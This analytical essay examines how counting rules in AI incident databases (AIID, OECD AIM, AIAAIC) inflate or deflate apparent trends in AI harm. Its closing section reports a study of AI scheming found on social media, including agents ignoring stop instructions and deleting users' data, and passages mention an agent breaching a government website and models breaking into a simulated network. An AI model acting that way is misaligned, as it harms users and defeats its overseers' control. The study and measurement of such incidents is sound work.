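# How counting rules for AI incidents shape apparent trends in AI harm

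## How news reports become an incident count

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or comes close to doing so. Examples include a driverless car killing a pedestrian and a face recognition system leading police to arrest the wrong person. Since 2019, several public databases have collected such events, mostly from news stories, and people who want to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous look at the yearly totals. Those totals depend on rules about which events to include, when to treat two stories as the same event, and which year to assign an event to. Changing these rules can change a total even if the amount of harm stays the same.

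These databases are modeled on aviation. *Defining an “AI Incident”*, from the AI Incident Database, attributes much of the gain in air safety to a shared archive of accidents and close calls, and reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Collectors of AI incidents mostly lack the expert investigators that aviation has, and they lack a measure of total use, such as passenger miles, to divide by. For most uses of AI, no public figures show how many people use a system or how often.

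An *incident report* is one source document that describes an event, such as a news article, a court filing or a social media post. An *incident record* is a database's single entry for an event, with one or more reports attached. The *counting unit* is what the total counts, such as reports, events, fraud campaigns or people harmed. A *counting rule* determines what becomes a record and when several reports share one. Counting rules can be written in an editors' manual or built into software, for example as the number of days a program keeps adding articles to an event.

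### Three databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide whether it concerns a new event or one already recorded. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), written by the database's two incident editors, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The editors record what sources allege and do not judge whether it is true. The AIID credits Atherton alone with 902 new incidents, well over half of its total, so the number of new records depends in part on one person's working hours.

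The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) comes from an expert group of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. AIM automates most of the work that editors do at AIID. It takes clusters of articles from Event Registry, a news-tracking service, and uses language models to identify the clusters that describe harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. AIM also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to such harm.

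AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on AI's reputational risks and later became an open public resource. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes its definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and is "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". The definition requires an incident to become public but does not mention harm to anyone. The repository also includes controversies and systems that are automated but not AI.

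These differences affect whether a database counts the smog from the gas turbines of a data centre run by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. AIAAIC has an entry on it. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) object to the entry because no AI application produced the smog. AIID's editors would probably leave it out too, because they ask whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and don't consider an AI company's involvement enough. The OECD's definition is more likely to include the smog, since it covers indirect harm to the environment from the development of a system.

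The databases differ even more in size than in scope. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, whose co-authors include AIID's McGregor, found 1,460 incidents in AIID, against 9,218 incidents and a further 5,312 hazards in AIM. Both databases probably draw on many of the same stories, so adding their totals would count some events twice. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, pooled 9,705 entries from AIID, AIM and AIAAIC and left the duplicates in. The duplicates matter little for a catalogue of types of response, but they mean that 9,705 is not a count of distinct events. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, needed something closer to such a count to compare incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. They dropped AIM entries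 that described no actual harm and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents from all three databases between January 2016 and early September 2026, fewer than the 9,218 that AIM alone had listed earlier that year.

### From event to total

Most harmful events never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters that an event must pass through to be included. Someone must be able to detect the harm, someone must recognise AI's part in it, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who will report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. In the paper's example of an event that drops out, a credit-scoring model penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No one affected has the money to pursue a claim, no journalist writes about it, and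 the lender eventually replaces the model. By contrast, a shocking reply from a chatbot in the United States passes all six filters easily when it spreads online and forces the company to issue a statement.

Because an event has to pass every filter, the losses multiply. Suppose each of the six filters lets through half of the events that reach it. Then one event in 64 gets into the database. If newspapers take more interest in AI and the share of events that somebody reports rises from a half to three quarters, the database receives 50 per cent more events that year, even if no more harm occurred.

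The database's maintainers then decide whether each new report describes an event already on file. In a missed match, two reports of one event end up in separate records, which inflates the total. In a false match, reports of different events share a record, and an event disappears from the count. Allmendinger and colleagues, who used a language model to group records, told it to keep records apart when unsure, reasoning that a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. This rule is sensible for an archive, but it means that doubtful cases push the total upwards.

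A record then needs a date before it can enter a yearly total. That date could be the day the harm began, the day a newspaper reported it, the day a lawyer filed suit or the day an editor created the record. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that these dates can be months or years apart. Sources often omit the most important one, the day the harm began. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, 1,036 had a known start date for the harm. For the other 865, or 46 per cent, the researchers used the date under which the database lists the incident. Their results held under either date, but those results concern disclosure by companies, not the number of incidents per year.

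Only now can anyone count. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes how much people use AI (the *exposure*, or opportunity for harm), how often a given amount of use does harm, and how readily people notice and report that harm. The counting rule adds a further factor, the number of records that an event leaves behind once it gets in. Roughly:

recorded total = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the database × records per harm

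A database that always makes three records for every two events overstates the number of events by half, but the growth rate it shows is still right because the error is the same every year. If it makes three records for every two events one year and four the next, it shows a rise of a third even when the number of events has not changed. A crude rule that stays the same can therefore measure a trend better than a careful one that keeps changing. AIID's rules do change. Its statement on defining incidents describes the criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules.

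### One set of reports, five totals

An invented example makes the effect of the rules visible. Twelve reports appear in one year.

- Six concern a single robotaxi crash that injured one pedestrian. Five of them come out in the same week; the sixth, a month later, reports that the pedestrian has sued.
- Three concern a fraud campaign in which one gang used a deepfake video of a bank's chief executive to take money from 40 people.
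- Two concern court filings with invented citations, by two lawyers in two different cases who had used the same AI tool. Each filing cost one opposing party time and money.
- One is an article on the spread of such filings. It describes the pattern and reports no further case, which makes it a *composite narrative*.

| Counting rule | Crash | Fraud campaign | Court filings | Trend article | Total |
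|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per report | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| One per event as software groups the news | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| One per event as editors merge reports | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The same, with variants folded in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| One per harmed party | 1 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 43 |

The count of twelve measures the volume of coverage. The software arrives at six because it has stopped adding articles to the crash by the time the lawsuit story appears, and because it counts the trend article as an event. Both mistakes occur in practice. AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. Mengesha and colleagues found composite narratives among AIM's entries. If the crash had happened in December, the lawsuit story would have added an incident to the next year's total, even though the car hit nobody that year.

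Editors following AIID's guide would normally count four incidents. They treat a lawsuit as a later stage of the event that led to it, and they require a specific event before they create a record. Reports that don't meet the second requirement can accumulate. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, reported that two years after AIID's launch the review queue had a backlog of "issues", meaning risks and concerns without a qualifying event. The total of three comes from treating the second court filing as a *variant*, AIID's term for a distinct event that involves the same AI system as an incident already on file and has similar causes and harm.

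The last row counts people and institutions instead of events, and the fraud campaign accounts for most of its total. Counting harms would give yet another total, since one victim can suffer in several ways. The scheme in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), which grew out of AIAAIC, lets annotators list as many harms as they identify for one incident.

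Suppose the next year brings the same events with one difference. If the pedestrian's lawsuit produces three late stories, months apart, the software's total rises from six to eight although nobody has suffered any additional harm, and the editors' total stays at four. If ten lawyers file invented citations instead of two, with one article on each, the editors' total triples to twelve. The total with variants folded in stays at three, although the courts have five times as many bad filings to deal with. If the gang defrauds 400 people instead of 40 and the newspapers print the same three articles, only the last row changes, from 43 to 403.

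Someone who wants to learn which new kinds of failure have appeared loses little from counting variants as one incident, but a court dealing with false citations needs a count of every filing. Anyone who cites a rise in AI incidents likewise needs to know which total can show a trend for their purpose.

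## Counting one record per event, merged by editors

The AIID's editors count events because they want people to learn from each one. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began the work in 2018, when companies were repeating the same mistakes with AI and nobody kept a shared record of them. He took aviation and nuclear power as his models, and argues that without such a record every product team starts from zero.

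Someone who wants to learn from a robotaxi crash needs everything known about it in one place. A tenth news story usually adds little to the first nine, but later documents, such as a regulator's findings, a recall notice or a court filing, often contain the best evidence of the cause. If each of these documents had its own record, a reader who looked up the crash could miss them, and the total would rise without any new crash. Merging also makes the total less sensitive to press interest, since a crash with one article and a crash with sixteen each add one.

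### From report to record

Under Atherton and McGregor's many-to-one rule, any number of reports can support one record, and a second outlet's story, a lawsuit or a regulator's response does not by itself create another. In their example, a local report describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, and a regulator later investigates. The regulator's notice goes into the record of the obstruction. Recall notices usually go into existing records too, but they sometimes reveal previously unreported crashes, which can have their own records. Editors therefore have to read each notice instead of sorting it by document type.

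An event qualifies for the database if an editor can answer yes to five questions:

1. Is there a specific event? A single occurrence or a traceable series counts, while a trend or a general criticism does not.
2. Is there an identifiable AI system? Editors need not know which model it was, but the source has to establish that AI played a part.
3. Did the system help to cause the harm? It need not be the only cause or the main one.
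4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm? Someone or something has to have suffered more than ordinary inconvenience, or come close to it.
5. Is the evidence adequate? At least one source has to support the essential facts, and the editor has to be able to express any doubt without drifting into speculation.

Many events people would call AI failures don't pass the fourth question. If a chatbot service goes down for thousands of users, editors record nothing unless the outage had a serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care. If a lawyer's AI tool invents a citation and the lawyer catches it in a draft, editors normally treat it as a product error, but it becomes an incident once the lawyer files it in court. An event is a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power is a near harm, but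 a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually isn't. The two malfunctions may be identical, so a researcher measuring how often robots malfunction needs a different count.

Before creating a record, the editor searches the existing ones by company, system, place, case name and distinctive phrases from the source. The search can end in four ways:

- The source mainly adds to an event already on file, and the editor attaches it there.
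- It describes a distinct event that closely resembles one on file, and the editor considers making it a variant.
- The event differs in a meaningful way in its actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm. The editor creates a new incident and may link it to others as "related".
- The source describes no qualifying event. The editor files it as an issue, or leaves it out.

A typical issue is a paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to an attack that nobody has yet carried out. When the boundary is unclear, the person entering the report should save the report and ask for an editorial review. These steps are easy to apply to a car crash but harder to apply when one system repeatedly makes the same mistake.

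### A system that errs thousands of times

Variants and issues both date from 2022. The database then held more than 300 incidents, a number that had more than doubled within the year. In a blog post on their proposal, McGregor and colleagues predicted that generative AI would soon make the growth curve vertical.

The paper illustrates the problem with face recognition at Israeli checkpoints. McGregor and colleagues had at least nine reports that Israeli forces were using such systems on Palestinians, but no report of a particular person being misidentified. The reports described a serious risk but did not fit in a database of events. They created the category of issues for such reports, following computer security, where the standard public catalogue treats a flaw in software separately from an actual exposure of someone's data.

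They then supposed the opposite, that somebody reports every misidentification. Each report would take an editor's time and need further work to investigate and classify. Editors could not keep up by hand, and readers would learn little from the hundredth record that they hadn't learned from the first. But if the editors put everything in one record, nobody could look up or cite a particular case. The variant was a compromise in which a repeat of a known incident would be filed under the first one with its own sub-number.

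The proposed identifier has the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. The namespace is the body that issued the number, so AIID:100.7 would mean the seventh variant of the AIID's Incident 100. A plain incident number would still refer to the event first reported, so old citations would keep working. The namespace was meant for a future in which many countries ran databases and shared their records. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that this network had not developed as he had hoped, partly because companies fear that written accounts of harm will help people who sue them.

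The proposal produces two totals, incidents alone and incidents plus variants, that can grow at very different rates. If a language model makes 5,000 similar harmful errors, the first total rises by one and the second by 5,000.

Version 2 of the guide keeps the three tests for a variant. The event should normally involve the same system as a known incident, and its causes and harms should each be substantially similar. This is looser than the 2022 definition, which required the same causes. Atherton and McGregor advise that if the system is unknown in either event, linking them as related incidents is usually safer than recording a variant. Editors may also open a new record when merging events would hide distinct people, places, official responses or historical significance.

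Invented legal citations show how much the exceptions matter. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 records that the database added from May to July 2026. At least eight of them concern AI-related errors in lawyers' filings, each in a different case. Only three of the eight titles name a tool, and each names a different one (Claude, ChatGPT and Westlaw's CoCounsel). None of the eight is an obvious variant of another, so each adds one to the total. If courts made lawyers disclose which tool they had used, editors could classify more such filings as variants. The number of new incidents could then fall even if the number of filings with these errors stayed the same.

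Editors also record events separately when they know which product was involved. The same batch has separate records for four violent episodes in which the attacker reportedly or allegedly consulted ChatGPT: a mass shooting at Florida State University, the killing of two doctoral students in Florida, a school stabbing in Finland and an attempted stabbing at a police station in Israel. An editor who read the variant tests broadly might have recorded one incident and three variants. Recording four incidents is also defensible, because the people, places and investigations differ and because a product can change a great deal under the same name.

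### Campaigns that count twice

A fraud ring or a propaganda operation is harder to divide into incidents than a crash. Editors may treat a coordinated campaign as one incident when the source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They usually prefer separate incidents when sources independently document distinct victims, dates, countries or mechanisms, and when separate records would help people find them. Version 2 makes explicit that editors may do both. A campaign and an event within it can each have a record, even if the same report supports both. Editors link the two records as related incidents and don't treat either as a duplicate.

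An episode can therefore count twice by design. This helps readers, since some will look for the operation and others for one notorious video. Editors may not create a record for every post, image or payment, because each needs its own documentation and a reason for people to look it up.

The AI Incident Database has at least two records for the Russian-aligned propaganda campaign known as Operation Overload, or Matryoshka. *Incident 1060* covers the first three months of 2025, when the campaign reportedly used AI-generated voices and images to impersonate people and institutions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, analysed at least 135 of the campaign's posts. One was a viral video claiming that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine. The database lists that video separately as Incident 1061.

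The campaign appears in older records as well. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 909* concerns videos that impersonated academics, and its editor's note traces the campaign back to September 2023. Incident 929 in the AI Incident Database covers deepfakes and fake news sites before Germany's federal election of February 2025. It has 16 reports attached and combines Matryoshka with two other campaigns, Doppelgänger and Storm-1516. The guide's rules could support several ways of dividing this material:

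| How editors divide the material | Records |
|---|---|
| One record for the whole operation since 2023 | 1 |
| One each for the academics, the German election and the posts of early 2025 | 3 |
| The same three, plus the USAID video (the AIID's actual choice) | 4 |
| The same four, with the German record split among its three campaigns | 6 |

All the totals describe the same videos, shown to the same audiences. A single record would need a source that presents everything since 2023 as one bounded operation. Six records would need sources that distinguish the operators, targets or methods of the three campaigns in Germany. The guide rules out separate records for every post, which would add at least 135.

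Adding or removing five records barely changes the total in a database with more than 1,800 incident numbers, but it matters more within a category. Atherton placed 25 of the 148 new records from May to July 2026 under political and civic influence operations, and five extra records would have raised that figure by a fifth. Someone charting AI propaganda by quarter could easily mistake that increase for a trend.

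In other cases, editors have put many victims or several events into one record. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people with voice-changing software. Another entry covers three events in which AI agents run by a safety-testing firm interacted with the staff and website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Both decisions fit the guide, since each case had one operator and one course of conduct.

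### Cases without clear edges

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the editors Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) searched more than 750 incidents for cases that strained the editing rules. They grouped the difficulties into four overlapping kinds but gave no figure for how often they occur.

Some events have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to influence decisions, and the harm continued long after the accusations, as some children went into foster care. The AIID has one record for the scandal, although an editor could count each family as a separate incident.

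Other events recur, such as crashes involving the same model of car. The database has a separate entry for each crash if the sources describe them separately, but often they don't. For example, an American regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, and reports of that sort can lack the details an editor needs to tell one crash from another. Journalists create the same problem when they combine several events into one story and leave out the specifics. The number of records then depends on how the sources describe the events, regardless of what the editors would prefer.

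A third group of harms falls on society at large. Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. The editors recorded it as an incident although no individual viewer had clearly suffered harm. Version 2 classifies a source as an issue rather than an incident if it reports only a statistical disparity and no identifiable events. A similar study published today might therefore add nothing to the incident total.

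The last difficulty is missing information. Outsiders rarely see the system's logs or settings, and sometimes the company has lost them too. Nobody can observe whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues expect these gaps to remain even where the law requires companies to report.

The paper also describes how far people agree when they classify incidents. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology developed a scheme for labelling harm, which annotators had applied to 214 AIID incidents. The developers repeatedly refined the definitions, examples and questions, which reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it, in part because annotators had different cultural and personal experience. The annotators were labelling existing records, but deciding where one event ends and the next begins probably takes at least as much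 judgement. Paeth and colleagues do not report how often two editors would divide the same reports in the same way. They also chose difficult cases instead of drawing a sample, so their study cannot show what share of the incident count depends on close calls.

### Discretion, capacity and changing rules

Much depends on the editor's judgment, because the rules are defaults and whether a separate record would be "useful for retrieval" depends on what an editor expects people to search for. Atherton and McGregor say that departures from the rules should be narrow, and that an editor whose departure affects a record's boundary should give the reason in a note. They also list biases to guard against, such as accepting weak allegations because they fit one's view of a company. The notes let a reader check a single decision, but they help less with a yearly total, because the reader would have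 to go through hundreds of records to find out how many could have been decided differently.

Editors also choose where to look, which affects the count. AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to read the local press and then work backwards through earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. At least 15 of the 148 records from May to July 2026 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The research improved the archive by adding cases that would otherwise have been hard to find, but it also means that roughly a tenth of that quarter's new records reflect one editor's interest in one country. Atherton explains this openly and tells readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

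The editors' limited capacity is a more serious problem for measuring trends. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget, rising hosting costs and more than 5,000 hand-annotated reports. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, counts each of the first 6,173 reports as a debate and credits an editing team of one person, Atherton. The 148 records from May to July average about 1.6 a day. From August to mid-November, the newest incident number rose from 1618 to 1828, or about two a day. Some of that increase may come from more harm, but it could equally come from longer hours, better tools or another search through old cases. If harmful events increased tenfold, a team this small could not raise its output to match, and the curve would flatten even though harm was rising.

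Atherton and McGregor largely concede the point. They list editor capacity, language, press freedom and access to courts as things that shape coverage, and write that a lack of records is not evidence that a country or sector has no incidents. McGregor's slides on deliberate misuse of AI carry the heading "We are approaching an infinity". He proposes having many databases, run by many organisations for different purposes, that share their data. Variants would also save some labour, though an editor still has to decide whether something is a variant.

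Version 2 repeats exactly the earlier guide's definitions of incidents and issues, as quoted by Paeth and colleagues. The changes concern boundary cases, such as the rule on campaigns. Researchers cannot simply date the change in that practice to October 2026, because Version 2 partly writes down what the editors were already doing, and the Operation Overload records had already split a campaign from one of its videos. Version 2 also applies by default only to new records and to old ones under active revision. Atherton and McGregor want any wider cleanup to be a separate project with a defined scope, so that others can review and undo it. This is careful archival practice, but until the cleanup happens, the yearly series mixes records made under different habits.

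Editors can also change the figures by merging entities, the labels that the database attaches to the companies, systems and groups in each incident, when two labels refer to the same thing. Suppose one spelling of a carmaker's name appears on 40 records and another on 25, with five records having both. If editors keep the first spelling, it will cover 60 records after the merge. A researcher tracking that label would see a rise of 50 per cent, even if the company's cars had caused no new incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn about this and advise researchers to note the date on which they took their data. Merging entities does not change the total number of incidents, but merging two incident records lowers it. Because editors retire one of the two incident numbers, the highest incident number can overstate how many incidents the database holds.

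In their guide, Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure and an account of what the database misses. One company may have more records than another because it sells more products or because editors have labelled its cases more thoroughly. They consider the database strongest as a map of documented events and weakest as a statistical census. McGregor made a bolder claim in his June post, where he called the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world" and pointed out that *The Guardian* had relied on its analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. The guide, published in October, gives little support for using the totals in that way.

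## Counting events that software finds in news and social media

Editors' working hours limit the AIID's total, but the OECD's monitor, AIM, uses software and would need only more computing time to handle a surge in harm. AIM gets its news from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day. By comparison, people had sent the AIID 5,866 submissions in its whole history when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in spring 2026.

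Coverage by software also depends less on what one person chooses to search for, which is how so many Kosovo cases entered the AIID. The entries that AIM dated 1 December 2026 came from Egypt, South Korea, Bangladesh, Denmark, Canada, Britain and the United States, without anyone having to choose those countries.

The biggest advantage of software for measuring trends is that it applies the same instructions to every article, so its error rate may stay steadier than that of human editors. If the operator improves the procedure, a computer can rerun it on old articles, which would take a small team of editors years. A consistent sample of media reports could show whether AI incidents were increasing even if, as the OECD wrote when it made the case for AIM, incidents in the media are "only the tip of the iceberg". Whether AIM provides a consistent sample depends on how its software turns articles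 into a total.

### How an article becomes an AIM entry

Event Registry groups news articles about the same happening into a cluster, which it calls an "event", and tags the cluster with concepts such as "self-driving car". If eight outlets report that a robotaxi injured a pedestrian, their articles form one event. Each day AIM retrieves about 1,000 clusters with AI-related tags. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reads each cluster's summary and filters out clusters that seem unrelated to harm. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

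The same two models then classify each of the eight articles, and the event takes the most common label. In the OECD's example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard because two of its three articles describe a hazard. If no article qualifies, AIM drops the event. Classifying the articles guards against a misleading summary, but it also lets journalists' framing affect the count. If five of the eight articles were about what robotaxis might do next and three were about the injured pedestrian, AIM could label the crash a hazard, lowering the incident total by one.

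A third model, o3-mini, uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm. To check whether the event is new, AIM turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and finds the ten existing entries with the most similar embeddings. The same model then assesses whether the event belongs with any of them. If not, AIM creates a new entry and the total rises by one.

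AIM runs this process daily, and its four-day limit on adding articles to an event is meant to capture the peak of coverage. In principle, the comparison with the ten closest entries could still match a story about the pedestrian's lawsuit six months later to the original event. But AIM writes an entry's summary only once, when it adds the event, so the software would compare a story about a court case with a summary of a collision and could easily treat them as two events.

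The limit of ten may also matter more as AIM grows. If the database already holds dozens of entries about fake investment adverts that impersonate politicians, the entry that matches a new article may be the eleventh most similar and will not be passed to o3-mini. The chance of missing a duplicate therefore probably rises with the number of similar entries.

Some late stories have become separate entries on AIM's website. One, dated 10 November 2026, is about Australia's plan for an AI regulator, which followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a health department website in June. The software labels the entry an incident because, according to its published reason, the breach had already caused harm and the regulator was secondary. A count by entry date puts the breach in November, and includes it twice if AIM also recorded it in June. An entry from the previous day covers four cases of South Korean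 pupils cheating in exams with smart glasses, which its summary dates to 2023.

Software can also combine unrelated events. One AIM entry of 1 December combines a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, with real attacks on Canadian government networks. AIM counts this entry as an incident and has a separate entry for what appears to be the same Canadian breach. If the software had separated the test from the attacks and grouped the Canadian stories together, AIM would still have had two entries, but one would have been for a laboratory test with no victim.

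### Ten entries a day or thirty

The OECD's description of its method gives two figures for the number of incidents and hazards AIM records each day. A summary table lists around 10, and a note below it gives an average of 30. Over a year, these rates would produce about 3,650 and 10,950 entries.

AIM's running total supports the higher figure, at least for late 2026. The website of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries when the newest was dated 10 November and about 19,533 when the newest was dated 1 December, an increase of about 28 a day. The figure of 10 may be left over from an earlier version of the software, in which case AIM's daily output has roughly tripled. The OECD does not explain the discrepancy, so a reader can't tell whether output tripled or, if it did, whether the cause was more harm, more news or a looser filter.

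The OECD documents one change of method, in November 2024. Its methodological note, *Event Registry data*, describes the earlier method. Event Registry trained a classifier on labelled sentences to recognise those that linked two names, such as a carmaker and its driver-assistance system, in a way that described an AI incident. The classifier therefore identified incidents from individual sentences, whereas the current models process a summary and then the articles.

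The definition of an incident also changed. Event Registry counted unexpected or unintended events that led to harm, potential harm or "deviations from expected performance", so a chatbot that went wrong without hurting anyone could be an incident. Its definition of AI was broad enough to include simple statistical credit scoring. Since November 2024, an incident has required actual harm, which should exclude some events that used to count. But the new definition may include others, because it clearly covers harmful use. The old wording fits deliberate misuse poorly, since a deepfake fraud works as the fraudster intends. The change could therefore have raised or lowered the total.

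Event Registry tested its classifier on sentences that were not in its training data. Of the sentences the classifier flagged as incidents, 89 per cent did describe incidents (its *precision*), and it found 90 per cent of the true incidents (its *recall*). The precision figure is hard to apply to daily news, because incidents make up a far smaller share of the news than of a test set. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 AI events on a given day are real incidents or hazards. If the software wrongly accepts one per cent of the other 970, it adds about 10 false entries to the 30 real ones. The OECD's description of the new method gives no error rates for classifying or grouping events.

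To make the series consistent, the OECD is re-annotating its older incidents and hazards with the new method, which should remove entries that no longer qualify. But as the OECD describes it, the work covers only events that AIM had already collected, so it can't add events that the old classifier missed or the old definition excluded. If the OECD removes old entries that fail the new test without adding missing ones that would pass, the series will show too few events in the early years and too steep a rise since then.

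The mix of entries also seems to have shifted. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, studied AIM's American entries in August 2024, before the change, and found that 25 per cent of incidents in the database were marked as future threats only. In the spring 2026 figures, hazards made up 37 per cent of entries. The two categories may not match exactly, and AI may pose more threats than it did in 2024. A new method that detects warnings more readily would also raise the share.

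The software may have changed again since the OECD described it. The OECD's description lists three labels (incident, hazard and unrelated), but the reasons published on AIM's website in late 2026 also mention "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". If AIM now files some follow-up stories under complementary information, fewer of them will inflate the total than in 2025. The OECD could also change the count by replacing GPT-4o with a newer model, even if its definitions stayed the same.

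### Six times as many incidents

In spring 2026, AIM listed 9,218 incidents, more than six times the AIID's 1,460, or ten times if AIM's hazards are included. By December, AIM had added another 5,000 entries, more than three times the AIID's spring total.

Some of the gap comes from events that the AIID's editors never saw, and some from what AIM accepts as an event. Of AIM's 20 newest entries on 1 December, eight were hazards, including a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. At least three of the 12 incidents described a pattern instead of a specific event: the loss of American farmland to data centres, the use of AI by traffickers in Romania, and a government agency's account of several AI-assisted cyberattacks. The AIID's editors would probably file such articles as issues or leave them out. Twenty entries are too few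 to estimate how much of AIM's database the editors would reject, but they suggest that a good part of AIM's lead comes from its scope.

Duplicates account for another part. Mengesha and colleagues found many more of them in AIM than in the AIID among records about chatbots and self-harm. They still consider a database that overcounts some events a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, since so much harm goes unreported. That is a fair reason to use the total to measure the scale of harm, but not how fast it is growing, because the share of duplicates can change from year to year.

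The OECD is cautious about the raw total. On AIM's website, it describes the tool as an "Automated media discourse monitor" and says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to attract more attention. Dividing by all AI news removes the part of a rise that comes from newspapers writing more about AI in general. It can also hide a real increase in harm, because a surge in stories about investment and new products lowers the share that are about incidents.

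The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also works with shares, sorting AIM's entries into 14 themes to find which take up a growing part of the coverage. A general boom in AI news affects these shares much less, because it lifts all the themes. Differences in how the press treats the themes can still distort the shares. Child safety cases often lead to lawsuits and hearings for years, and each new stage can become an entry, while a deepfake of an actress may drop out of the news in a week. Ledford warned of a similar distortion between industries. The 600 AIM incidents that affected American workers had 6,744 articles attached, and many came from entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes drew heavy coverage.

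### From 895 posts to 698 incidents

A count based on news will miss failures that no journalist covers, such as a coding agent deleting one developer's files. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for such cases on the social network X. They searched for *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share, and for related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction to stop.

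The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and had an image or a link to a shared chat. A fast language model screened them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the strength of the evidence in the remaining posts from 0 to 9. The researchers then deduplicated the posts that scored at least 5.

| Stage | Number left |
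|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Clusters of similarly worded posts | 809 |
| Groups after merging by product and action | 690 |
| Incidents after review | 698 |

The cut-off affects the total far more than deduplication does. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182.

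To remove duplicates, the software first grouped posts whose short summaries, written by Claude, used similar words. This reduced 895 posts to 809 clusters. Because two people can describe the same event in quite different words, a second step merged clusters that mentioned the same product and the same type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data". The posts had to fall within 60 days of each other and have an average wording similarity of at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 in the first step. The second step made 119 merges and left 690 groups.

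Merging in this way can create chains. If cluster A matches B, and B matches C, the software puts all three in one group, even if A and C would fail the test against each other. In one case it combined six posts about Claude deleting data, each from a different user with a different problem. The first post, from 27 December, was about a mobile app's folder. The next four were about a database, a set of bookmarks, user accounts and call recordings, and the last, from 4 March, was about a Downloads folder. Reviewers noticed the chain because the first and last posts were 67 days apart, and the rule cannot directly merge posts more than 60 days apart.

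Even without the chain, the time limit would not have stopped the software from merging the first five deletions, which fell within 51 days. The rule treats two reports of the same product doing the same kind of thing in the same two months as probable duplicates. That is a reasonable guess when such failures are rare, but a poor one once thousands of people let agents edit their files.

The review covered groups of three or more posts. Splitting the six deletions added five incidents, and splitting a group about the coding service Replit added four. Joining two groups about an agent that had publicly attacked a volunteer software maintainer removed one. The net gain of eight brought the total to 698. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this a manual review, but they list Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had scored the posts, as the software used for it.

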